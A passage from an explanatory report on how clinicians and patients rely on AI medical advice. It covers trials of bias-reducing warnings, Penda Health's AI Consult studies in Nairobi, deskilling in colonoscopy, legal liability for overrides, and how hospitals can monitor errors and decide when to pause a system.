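| Could ask the AI for answers from the start | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

These results suggest that the kind of practice matters, and that a student left alone with a hard case may learn little from it. The evidence is still weak, because the analysis covers only 389 of the 496 students, the outcome depends on a single case, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. The students also faced that case without AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking people to give reasons makes them better at rejecting a wrong recommendation.

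Junior clinicians seem to need a lot of help with that. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which they read medical information from GPT-4o that contained hallucinations, meaning statements the model had made up. They detected 15.8 percent of the hallucinations, and 13 percent of the clinicians detected none. This result is not comparable with the 62 percent in Pakistan, because a doctor can reach the right diagnosis without noticing every false statement. More worryingly, the junior clinicians did no better when the stakes were higher, so a hospital that wants its staff to check high-stakes recommendations first can't count on them to do so by instinct.

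### A rating and a traffic light for each recommendation

A physician who has taken a course must remember, perhaps months later during a busy shift, that the answer on her screen could be wrong. Software can remind her at that moment. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a reminder in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

Seventy-two physicians judged six vignettes and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers again inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three vignettes. These physicians also had AI training. They needed at least 10 hours of it, including practice in evaluating an LLM's output, according to the trial's entry on DecenTrialz, a website that lists clinical trials.

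The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw a two-part warning. The first part stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to give physicians realistic expectations. The second part varied by case and showed a numerical accuracy rating and a colored traffic light, both based on the average from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

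The case-specific part works as a rough second opinion. Suppose the three LLMs estimate the chance that ALS is the right diagnosis for the woman with drooping eyelids at 20, 15 and 10 percent. The average is 15 percent, so the light is red. The physician still has to find the right diagnosis herself, but the red light gives her a reason to go back to the case, where she can find the antibodies. If the light is green on another case, she can spend less time on it.

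If all of the improvement came from the three flawed vignettes, it was about 15 points on each, and the confidence interval would double, to between 3 and 28 points. Fifteen points is roughly two thirds of the estimated loss in the earlier trial, but the comparison is loose because the physicians and the version of ChatGPT were different.

The improvement may have come entirely from the sound vignettes, where a green light could have persuaded physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, the main question was whether the warning reduces uncritical acceptance of incorrect recommendations. To answer it, readers would need separate scores for sound and flawed vignettes, because an average combines the two.

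### Which part of the warning did the work

The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark statement and the traffic light, because one group saw both and the other saw neither. Researchers would need four groups: one with no warning, one with the statement, one with the light and one with both. With 72 physicians, each group would have only 18, so the trial would have to be larger.

The light probably mattered more, because the benchmark statement is the same for every recommendation and can't help a physician tell a good one from a bad one. The statement could even have done harm. If ChatGPT is right on 90 percent of benchmark questions, a physician who takes that figure at face value will expect fewer than one error in six vignettes, and here there were three. Most of the students in the study by Lyell and colleagues still made errors after receiving a general warning.

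The light may have worked, though, simply because it interrupted physicians and made them look again, which a prompt that carries no information might also do. Liu and Wu's reminders of responsibility improved diagnoses even though they contained no information about who was right. To test this, researchers could show a fifth group a plain request to double-check in randomly chosen cases, as often as the other groups see a red light.

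### When the light is green and the recommendation is wrong

The warning depends on three LLMs detecting the first one's errors. This was probably easier in the trial than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. If a recommendation cites an electromyogram that isn't in the case, another LLM has a good chance of flagging it. ChatGPT might well have flagged it too, if asked. But when an LLM makes a mistake by itself, it does so because the case is misleading or its training text was wrong, and either can lead another LLM to make the same mistake.

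Suppose a system makes 100 errors, and each of three checking models misses one error in five. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same error less than once in the hundred, on average (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But suppose 15 of the 100 errors come from an outdated guideline that all the models learned from. All three approve those 15, and the physician gets no warning about any of them. Using models from different companies helps only to the extent that they learned different things.

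Difficult cases can produce shared errors even without a shared source. In the Madrid simulation, family doctors often made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its suggestion. If people and an LLM often make the same mistakes, several LLMs presumably will too.

The checking models read the same chart as the system they check. If nobody has recorded the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart saw, all of them may approve the usual volume of fluid. Their agreement adds no information beyond the chart, and only someone at the bedside can supply the missing fact.

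Averaging the ratings can also hide a very low one. Ratings of 65, 65 and 65 have the same average as 95, 90 and 10, but in the second set one model has detected a serious problem, and it may be the only one that interpreted the blood test correctly. A developer could show all three ratings or base the color on the lowest. The second option would produce more red lights on sound advice, which could lead to alert fatigue.

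### How a warning can leave more errors uncaught

The light also changes what physicians do when it is green. Some will come to check only the red recommendations. Whether this leaves patients better off depends on how many errors the light catches:

share of errors caught = *f* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × *g*

Here *f* is the share of the system's errors that get a red light, *r* is the share of red-light errors that the physician catches, and *g* is the share of green-light errors that she catches.

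Suppose a clinician catches half of a system's errors without any warning. She is then given a light that marks doubtful recommendations red and the rest green. She studies the red ones closely and catches 90 percent of the errors among them, but she stops checking the green ones and misses every error there. If the light flags 80 of 100 errors, she catches 72, compared with 50 without it. If it flags only 40, she catches 36 and would have done better without it. To break even, the light has to flag about 56 percent of errors (0.5 ÷ 0.9).

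If she stays vigilant enough to catch a fifth of the errors under green lights, the break-even point falls to (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2), or 43 percent. A hospital can therefore make the warning safer either by improving the light or by getting staff to keep checking a few green recommendations at random.

A developer who wants to know *f* should measure it on the system's own errors, because a light that flags 90 percent of inserted errors might flag half of the real ones. The hospital can also add checks that don't rely on an LLM, such as a fixed upper limit for a drug's dose or a notice that a laboratory value is missing. These catch fewer kinds of error, but they won't fail just because several models learned the same wrong thing.

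### Whether an AI label makes doctors more careful

A label telling doctors that advice came from an AI system is a much simpler warning, but it doesn't seem to change much. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report from October, describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty received consultation advice, the kind a doctor gets from a specialist. They rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from.

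If the AI's advice was as sound as the specialist's, doctors had no reason to treat it differently, and rejecting it because of the label would have been underreliance. But similar adoption rates don't show that the doctors judged the advice on its merits. Doctors who adopted 80 percent of all recommendations, right or wrong, would also adopt advice from both sources at the same rate. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to insert the same errors into advice with each label.

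Doctors also have a reason to treat advice from a specialist and an LLM differently even when the two are equally accurate on average. A doctor usually asks a cardiologist for advice because the cardiologist knows more, and she doesn't repeat the cardiologist's work. But she can phone to ask what the advice is based on, and the cardiologist may have examined the patient. If she defers to an LLM in the same way, she gives up the check without having those safeguards. A label might remind her of this, but like the benchmark statement, it is the same on every recommendation, so it can't show her which one is wrong.

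### What a training course should test

A hospital can test whether its training course works by randomly assigning half its staff to take it this month and half to take it next month, and giving everyone the same test in between. All the staff eventually get the training, and the hospital can compare trained with untrained staff, which wasn't possible in the trials in Pakistan.

The test should measure both how often staff switch to sound advice and how often they refuse wrong advice, so it needs sound advice as well as seeded errors. A test with only errors would reward staff for rejecting everything. Suppose staff disagree with a system in 100 cases, and the system is right in 70 of them. Before the course, they accept 80 percent of the right advice and refuse 60 percent of the wrong advice, so they gain 56 correct answers and lose 12. After the course, they refuse 80 percent of the wrong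 advice but accept only half of the right advice, so they gain 35 and lose 6. Their net gain has fallen from 44 to 29, even though they now catch more of the system's errors.

The errors should require different kinds of checks to find. Ashoo separates three steps in verifying an LLM's answer. The first is to confirm that the sources exist and contain what the LLM claims. The second is to judge whether it interpreted them correctly, including whether it accounted for the patients a study excluded. The third is to decide whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. The ALS recommendation fails at the first step because the test it relies on doesn't exist. A course that uses only errors like that could teach people to look up references but leave them unable to spot a sound guideline applied to the wrong patient. In some cases, the error should be a danger that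 the system fails to mention.

Any habits that courses teach also need testing. In a review that Bihorac cites, W. Michael Brode advises doctors to form their own assessment before they consult AI. But Bihorac also describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI system grew less and less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy. Staff can follow the procedure and still accept wrong advice, so adopting the habit isn't enough to show that a course worked.

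To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 60 to 75 percent, each group needs about 150 cases in which the clinician was right at first and the advice was wrong. Thirty clinicians per group with five such cases each would provide that number, but somewhat more are needed because one person's answers tend to be similar. A small department could pool its results with those of other hospitals that use the same course.

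The test is fairer if it comes some weeks after the course, with new cases and the time limits of an ordinary shift. People who take it on the last afternoon of the course know what it is about and are looking for errors. Practice can begin in medical school. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students had a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then did a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot.

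If the hospital's software uses a traffic light to flag doubtful recommendations, some of the wrong recommendations in the test should have a green light. Staff who catch an error under a red light but miss a similar one under a green light are relying on the light. The hospital needs to know how often wrong advice gets a green light before it lets staff rely on it.

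## Checking after introduction that clinicians still catch errors

A test some weeks after a training course measures how well staff handle wrong recommendations at that point. Over the next year, they will use the system on hundreds of patients and find out what happened to many of them. Noticing bad results may eventually correct misplaced trust in the system, but the recommendations a clinician follows also affect which results she sees.

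### How outcomes can seem to confirm a wrong label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease, one at a time. The researchers told the physicians that an AI system had classified each patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

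The labels were wrong, because both groups of patients responded identically. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

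| | Drug worked | Drug was useless |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the other 30. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would have recovered. Anyone comparing these totals would think the AI was right. To see the error, they would have to compare only the treated patients, 70 percent of whom recovered in each group.

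In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians thought a useless drug worked, perhaps because they judged it by how often treated patients recovered and gave too little weight to those who recovered without it.

The same thing could happen on a ward. Suppose a system wrongly labels older patients as unlikely to benefit from rehabilitation. Doctors refer fewer of them, so fewer regain their strength, and the label looks accurate. Clinicians could discover the mistake only from the patients who are referred anyway.

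After the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average. (The researchers didn't ask this in the second experiment.) Neither this rating nor a physician's general attitude to AI predicted how differently that physician treated the two groups.

The physicians had some reason to defer to the labels. They knew nothing else about the disease, and the researchers hadn't told them whether anyone had validated the system. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring could be sensible under these conditions, but argue that the physicians' ratings of the drug should still have reflected the outcomes they saw. That argument seems right. No group saw the same labels attributed to a human expert, so the experiments don't show that AI labels are more persuasive than an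 expert's. But they show that feedback alone may not correct a false belief even when it is immediate and complete, and hospital feedback is usually neither.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

A hospital can make comparisons that an individual clinician can't. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, made several when it introduced an LLM called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult reads a clinical officer's notes during the visit and comments on the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. It shows a green checkmark if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up alert for a serious one. The clinician may ignore the yellow bell. She must acknowledge the red alert before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

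*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers about 39,600 visits to 15 clinics. (The abstract gives 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. For the others, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its output without showing it. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated 5,666 of the visits for errors.

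| Type of error | Relative reduction in the first month | Relative reduction after active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could be due to chance. The later reductions were statistically significant, with one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

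Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which AI Consult's last comment on any topic was still red. At first it was 35 to 40 percent both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those who didn't, so those who saw them were hardly acting on them. Managers found that the alerts were often slow to appear and that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine. The team made the software faster and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. At each clinic, colleagues who used the tool well explained its strengths and limits. Managers also told each clinician how her rate compared with her peers'. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. Penda did all this at once, so nobody can tell which measure helped most, and some of the improvement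 may have come from practice.

The average also hid that the clinicians who left the most alerts in red got worse toward the end of the study. Their rate rose again, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged.

The colors helped identify visits with errors in diagnosis or treatment. Raters found diagnostic errors in 46 percent of visits that ended with a red comment on the diagnosis, 35 percent of those that ended with a yellow one and 21 percent of those that ended with a green one. For treatment, the figures were 68, 54 and 34 percent. Clinicians therefore still needed to check for errors after a green checkmark, since about one in five diagnoses and one in three treatment plans that received one contained an error. For tests, the color had no clear relation to errors.

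These results depend on what clinicians wrote down, because AI Consult comments on their notes and the raters judged notes too. A clinician who examined patients as before but recorded more of what she did would appear to make fewer errors. This may partly explain why errors in the history fell the most. OpenAI, whose model runs AI Consult, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Patients' reports didn't confirm the benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients who don't seek care elsewhere haven't necessarily been treated well, either. Those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medication (7.9 versus 12.3 percent), perhaps because they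 had got what they came for.

Clinicians' own stories also give a one-sided picture, because clinicians remember the errors a tool catches but may never learn of errors that both they and the tool missed. For example, Michigan Public (2026) quotes a Penda clinician named Njeri, who credits AI Consult with a diagnosis she would otherwise have missed in a child who may need surgery. She may well be right, but her story covers only an error that was caught.

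### The randomized trial that followed

A later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed patients for longer. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital visit or a missed diagnosis.

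Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment may have reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics supplied many more patients to one group than to the other. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the other. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

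As in the earlier study, experts rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult more highly. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded. They judged 918 of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases.

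Most of the 716 unjustified choices must have been failures to follow advice, because clinicians fully followed an alert only 195 times. Penda's main problem therefore seems to have been underreliance, and a campaign against automation bias might have made it worse. The trial offered no incentives to use the tool, unlike the active rollout in the earlier study.

The review provides much less evidence about whether clinicians reject bad advice, because only 42 of the alerts were unsafe. If clinicians had rejected half of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true rejection rate would run from about 35 to 65 percent. The sample also contained only red alerts, so it couldn't show how often clinicians caught a mistake that AI Consult had marked green.

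### When doctors' notes look the same with and without AI

Researchers in China looked for signs that doctors were simply adopting an LLM's output. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and then gives the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals. Two thirds of the patients used PreA, some with help from staff, and the rest didn't. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA without help and 4.4 minutes for those who hadn't used it.

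If specialists had been pasting PreA's text into their records, their notes on patients who had used PreA should have looked different from their notes on other patients. Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two apart, and it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant difference in what specialists recorded about history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They regard these results as compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt PreA's text.

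It is good evidence against widespread copying, but it doesn't show that the specialists checked anything. A doctor can accept a diagnosis and write it in her own words. If the chatbot usually suggests what she would have concluded anyway, her notes will look the same whether or not she checks its suggestions. Suppose PreA was wrong about 35 of the 691 patients who used it alone and the specialists followed it every time. A classifier would be unlikely to detect 35 altered notes spread over 24 specialties.

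Other results from the trial are compatible with both careful checking and blind trust. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading a report. When the researchers compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes, the diagnoses agreed in 67 percent of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6 percent. The remaining notes had no diagnosis to compare, so agreement was above 90 percent among the cases that could be compared. That could mean that PreA was nearly always right or that doctors rarely questioned it. 63 of the 111 specialists named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, so evidently many of them took these suggestions into account.

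Shadow mode would have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers could have hidden some of PreA's output, as in the Madrid experiment, and counted how often specialists made the same wrong diagnoses without seeing it. Better still, experts could have identified PreA's errors and checked how many appeared in the specialists' decisions.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

Even a careful clinician may become worse at catching errors if she rarely works without the system. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system at the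 end of 2021. The centers then performed some colonoscopies with AI and others without it, depending on the date.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that the doctors had come to depend on the AI and were less focused without it.

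Something else may have changed between the two periods. The centers performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including 734 with AI. Doctors with a heavier workload may have searched less thoroughly. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent without it a few months earlier. AI generally raises detection in colonoscopy trials, so this drop suggests that patients or working conditions had changed. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though it may be long enough to lose a habit of searching carefully.

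The study is a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that AI caused this drop. To show that, researchers would need a comparison group of doctors who worked over the same months and had never used the AI. Wang and Baiocchi define the "skilling effect" by comparing how clinicians perform when they lose a system after using it with how they would perform if they had never had it. To measure it, they propose a trial in which some clinicians always have the system, others never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different, randomly chosen times.

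Penda's results suggest the opposite. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first comment on any topic was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who saw its output, but stayed at 45 to 50 percent among those who didn't. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. This comparison is stronger than the Polish one because both groups worked over the same period. But nobody took AI Consult away from the first group to see whether the improvement lasted. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that avoided red comments rather than to treat patients better.

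The design may explain part of the contrast. AI Consult comments on what a clinician has already written, so she has to think first, whereas colonoscopy AI marks the growth while the doctor is still looking for it. If this is the reason, a hospital worried about clinicians losing skills has another reason to ask them to answer before seeing the AI's output. No experiment has directly compared how the two designs affect skills.

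### The legal risk of disagreeing

A clinician who can spot a wrong recommendation may still follow it if she expects to be blamed, for instance by a jury, for overriding it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors and judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, participants did not similarly favor doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

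In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether to side with the patient who sued.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
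| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but often raises false alarms | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants blamed her most when the AI had been right. A correct override doesn't lead to this kind of lawsuit, but she can't be sure at the time whether hers is correct. If she thinks a flag is probably false, ordering another scan protects her better than trusting her own judgment. The patient then gets a scan that may be unnecessary, and the department records one more accepted recommendation.

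Information about false alarms removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case, but the smaller drop in the cancer case could be due to chance. Hospitals therefore have a legal as well as a clinical reason to keep good records of how often a system is wrong.

These participants read short descriptions without hearing expert witnesses or debating with other jurors, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury, so the percentages don't predict how often doctors would lose in court. They are more useful as evidence of what a doctor might reasonably fear. A hospital can't remove that fear, but it can avoid adding to it by promising not to discipline anyone for a good-faith override, and by asking for a one-line reason in the chart when the stakes are high. A note such as "dialysis patient, fluid restricted" gives a later reviewer the evidence behind the decision.

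### What to log

Monitoring should let a hospital work out what happened after each recommendation, without much extra typing for staff.

| What to log | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, its input data and the system's version | Finding errors that follow an update or affect one group of patients |
| When the recommendation appeared and whether the clinician opened it | Separating advice she rejected from advice she never saw |
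| Her first judgment, if the procedure asks for one | Finding out whether the advice changed her mind |
| Her final decision, with a short reason for high-stakes overrides | Judging whether the override was justified |
| Later evidence, such as a biopsy, a blood culture or a return visit | Establishing whether the recommendation was right |

An infant's death early in Penda's first study shows why the second row matters. The child had a fever, vomiting and low oxygen, and AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them, because alerts were not yet reliably visible and Penda wasn't tracking acknowledgments. Without knowing that, Penda couldn't tell whether it needed to repair the software or find out why the clinician had dismissed the alerts.

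### How to read an override rate

The override rate is the share of recommendations that clinicians don't follow. Hospitals can calculate it easily, but it is hard to interpret. A rate of 1 percent may be fine if the system is wrong in one case out of 200. If it is wrong in one case out of 20, clinicians are catching only a fifth of its errors, even if every override is justified.

Two wards with the same override rate can also differ widely in how well they catch errors. Suppose each ward receives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and overrides 60, a rate of 6 percent. Staff on the first ward reject 45 wrong recommendations and 15 right ones, so they miss 5 errors. Staff on the second reject 5 wrong recommendations and 55 right ones, so they miss 45 errors.

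To tell such wards apart, someone has to review a sample of cases, including ones in which the clinician followed the advice. Suppose a department overrides 60 of 1,000 recommendations in a month. Reviewers examine all 60 and find that the advice was wrong in 40. They also examine 200 of the 940 accepted recommendations, chosen at random, and find four wrong ones. That suggests about 19 errors among all 940 (4 ÷ 200 × 940), so clinicians rejected about 40 of 59 wrong recommendations, or 68 percent. Because the estimate rests on only four missed errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 89 percent. Several months of reviews would narrow this range. (The 68 percent is not quite the refusal rate defined earlier, which also requires the clinician's first judgment.)

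Reviewers should not know whether the clinician followed the advice, because knowing could influence their opinion of the advice. They will also disagree. In Penda's first study, two physicians who rated the same diagnosis on a five-point scale came within one point of each other only 69 percent of the time. The results are more dependable when two people review each case and a third settles disagreements.

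A hospital should be careful about turning the override rate into a target. Penda had reason to lower its left-in-red rate, since most of its red alerts were sound. But about 4 percent of the alerts in the later trial were unsafe, so a clinician who follows every alert will sometimes follow unsafe advice. By the end of the first study, the best-ranked tenth of clinicians had left-in-red rates of zero. They may have dealt with every alert properly, or they may have learned to change their notes until the red disappeared. A manager who praises a low rate without reading any of the cases could be rewarding either behavior.

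### When and how to insert errors

Seeded errors let a department test its staff without waiting months for the system to make enough mistakes, but a hospital must never put a false recommendation into the record of a patient under treatment. The safest method is to use old cases with known outcomes in a copy of the software that can't send orders or reports. Shadow mode is a good source of errors for these cases because it records the system's real mistakes, which may be harder to spot than invented ones.

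An imaging department could test clinicians in conditions closer to everyday work by mixing a few old scans into the normal worklist. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener immediately afterward. In a hospital, the software would have to intercept the radiologist's report before anyone acted on it and then reveal the test. If the department can't guarantee this, it should keep the test separate from live work. It should also avoid adding test cases when staff are behind.

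Staff should know that tests take place, though not when, and that managers will use the results to fix the procedure rather than to punish people. If 30 clinicians each judge 20 cases, and the system's advice is wrong in three of them, the department collects 90 responses to wrong advice. That is enough to estimate the refusal rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. The other 17 cases show whether staff still accept good advice.

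It makes sense to run the test before the system goes live, again about three months later, and after any major update. Each round should include some cases without AI. If the hospital introduces the system in different departments at different times, it can compare staff who have used it for months with staff who haven't started, which the Polish study couldn't do.

### What should trigger a pause

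The hospital should decide in advance what would make it stop showing recommendations, because agreeing on a limit is harder after something has gone wrong. Some faults justify an immediate pause, such as one that hides alerts or attaches them to the wrong patient. Serious harm or a near miss after a wrong recommendation that nobody questioned also justifies an immediate pause, at least until the hospital knows whether other patients are at risk. A sharp fall in the share of seeded errors that clinicians refuse is a reason to pause the riskiest uses while the department finds the cause.

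To detect gradual changes, the department needs a numerical limit. Suppose reviewers check 200 accepted recommendations a month and normally find about four errors. If the true rate stays the same, they will find 10 or more in fewer than one month in 100, so 10 is a reasonable limit. They will reach it in about three months out of four if the rate triples, but in only slightly more than one month out of four if it doubles. To detect smaller changes quickly, the department has to review more cases or add up results over several months.

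Pausing the software can also harm patients. During Penda's first study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who had no access to AI Consult. The software, running in shadow mode, had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Where possible, a hospital should therefore switch off only the affected recommendations, or stop showing them to one department, and keep the rest. Running the paused part in shadow mode lets the hospital test a repair before clinicians see the output again.

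Staff must also be able to work safely when the system is off. If everyone has used it for every patient for two years, nobody will know whether they can. Regular sessions without AI, scheduled when a senior colleague is available, give clinicians practice and show the hospital whether it could safely pause the system.

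## Helping patients judge decisions that AI has influenced

What patients can check depends on whether their doctor used AI or they asked a chatbot themselves. A hospital's monitoring helps patients whose doctors use AI, although they usually hear only the decision. It can't protect someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home.

| Situation | What the patient can check | What she usually can't check |
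|---|---|---|
| She consults a chatbot alone | Whether she has told it everything relevant, and whether a pharmacist, nurse or official health website agrees | Which of several plausible diagnoses fits best |
| Her clinician used AI | Whether the facts about her are right, whether the clinician made a separate assessment, and what the alternatives are | Whether the system read her scan correctly |

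The first situation is common in the United States. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, 25 percent said they use chatbots to find out what is causing their symptoms, and 15 percent said they use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. The two situations overlap, since 22 percent said they use a chatbot to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis.

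### Chatbots alone and with their users

An LLM that does well on medical exams may still be little help to someone who has to describe her own symptoms and decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote 10 scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on which of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a person in each scenario should consider. Participants read up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three LLMs or whatever they would normally use at home, which was most often a search engine or a trusted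 website such as the National Health Service's.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the LLMs.

| LLM | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

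Participants who used an LLM named a relevant condition in fewer than 35 percent of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 45 percent. People without an LLM chose the right care about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

The LLMs were much better at naming conditions than at choosing the right care, which usually matters more for a patient. She doesn't need to know whether her pain comes from gallstones or a kidney stone, as long as she sees a doctor in time.

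### Where the conversations broke down

The first problem was that the LLMs often lacked necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, participants gave only part of it at the start. In seven of these, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so a doctor asks about them.

The answers could also depend on small differences in wording. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

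Participants then had trouble identifying the correct suggestions. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were correct. Participants' final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7 percent of these were correct. Choosing from the suggestions at random would have given about 34 percent, so their judgment improved accuracy very little. One participant trusted a suggestion because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have deliberately withheld some information and used it to test the LLM's suggestions, which is closer to a real check.

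The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each. Someone with real symptoms might try harder, or be too frightened to type a full account. The scenarios also mostly covered common conditions, which people can often recognize or look up, so an LLM might help more with a rare disease.

### Whether newer models do better with real users

The three LLMs date from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable. A newer model might get a fuller account from the patient through better questions. Greater medical knowledge alone would probably help less, because the LLMs in the experiment could already identify the relevant conditions in more than 90 percent of cases.

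Developers can't settle this by having another LLM play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of conversations, far more often than real people. The simulated patients' scores were also unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard.

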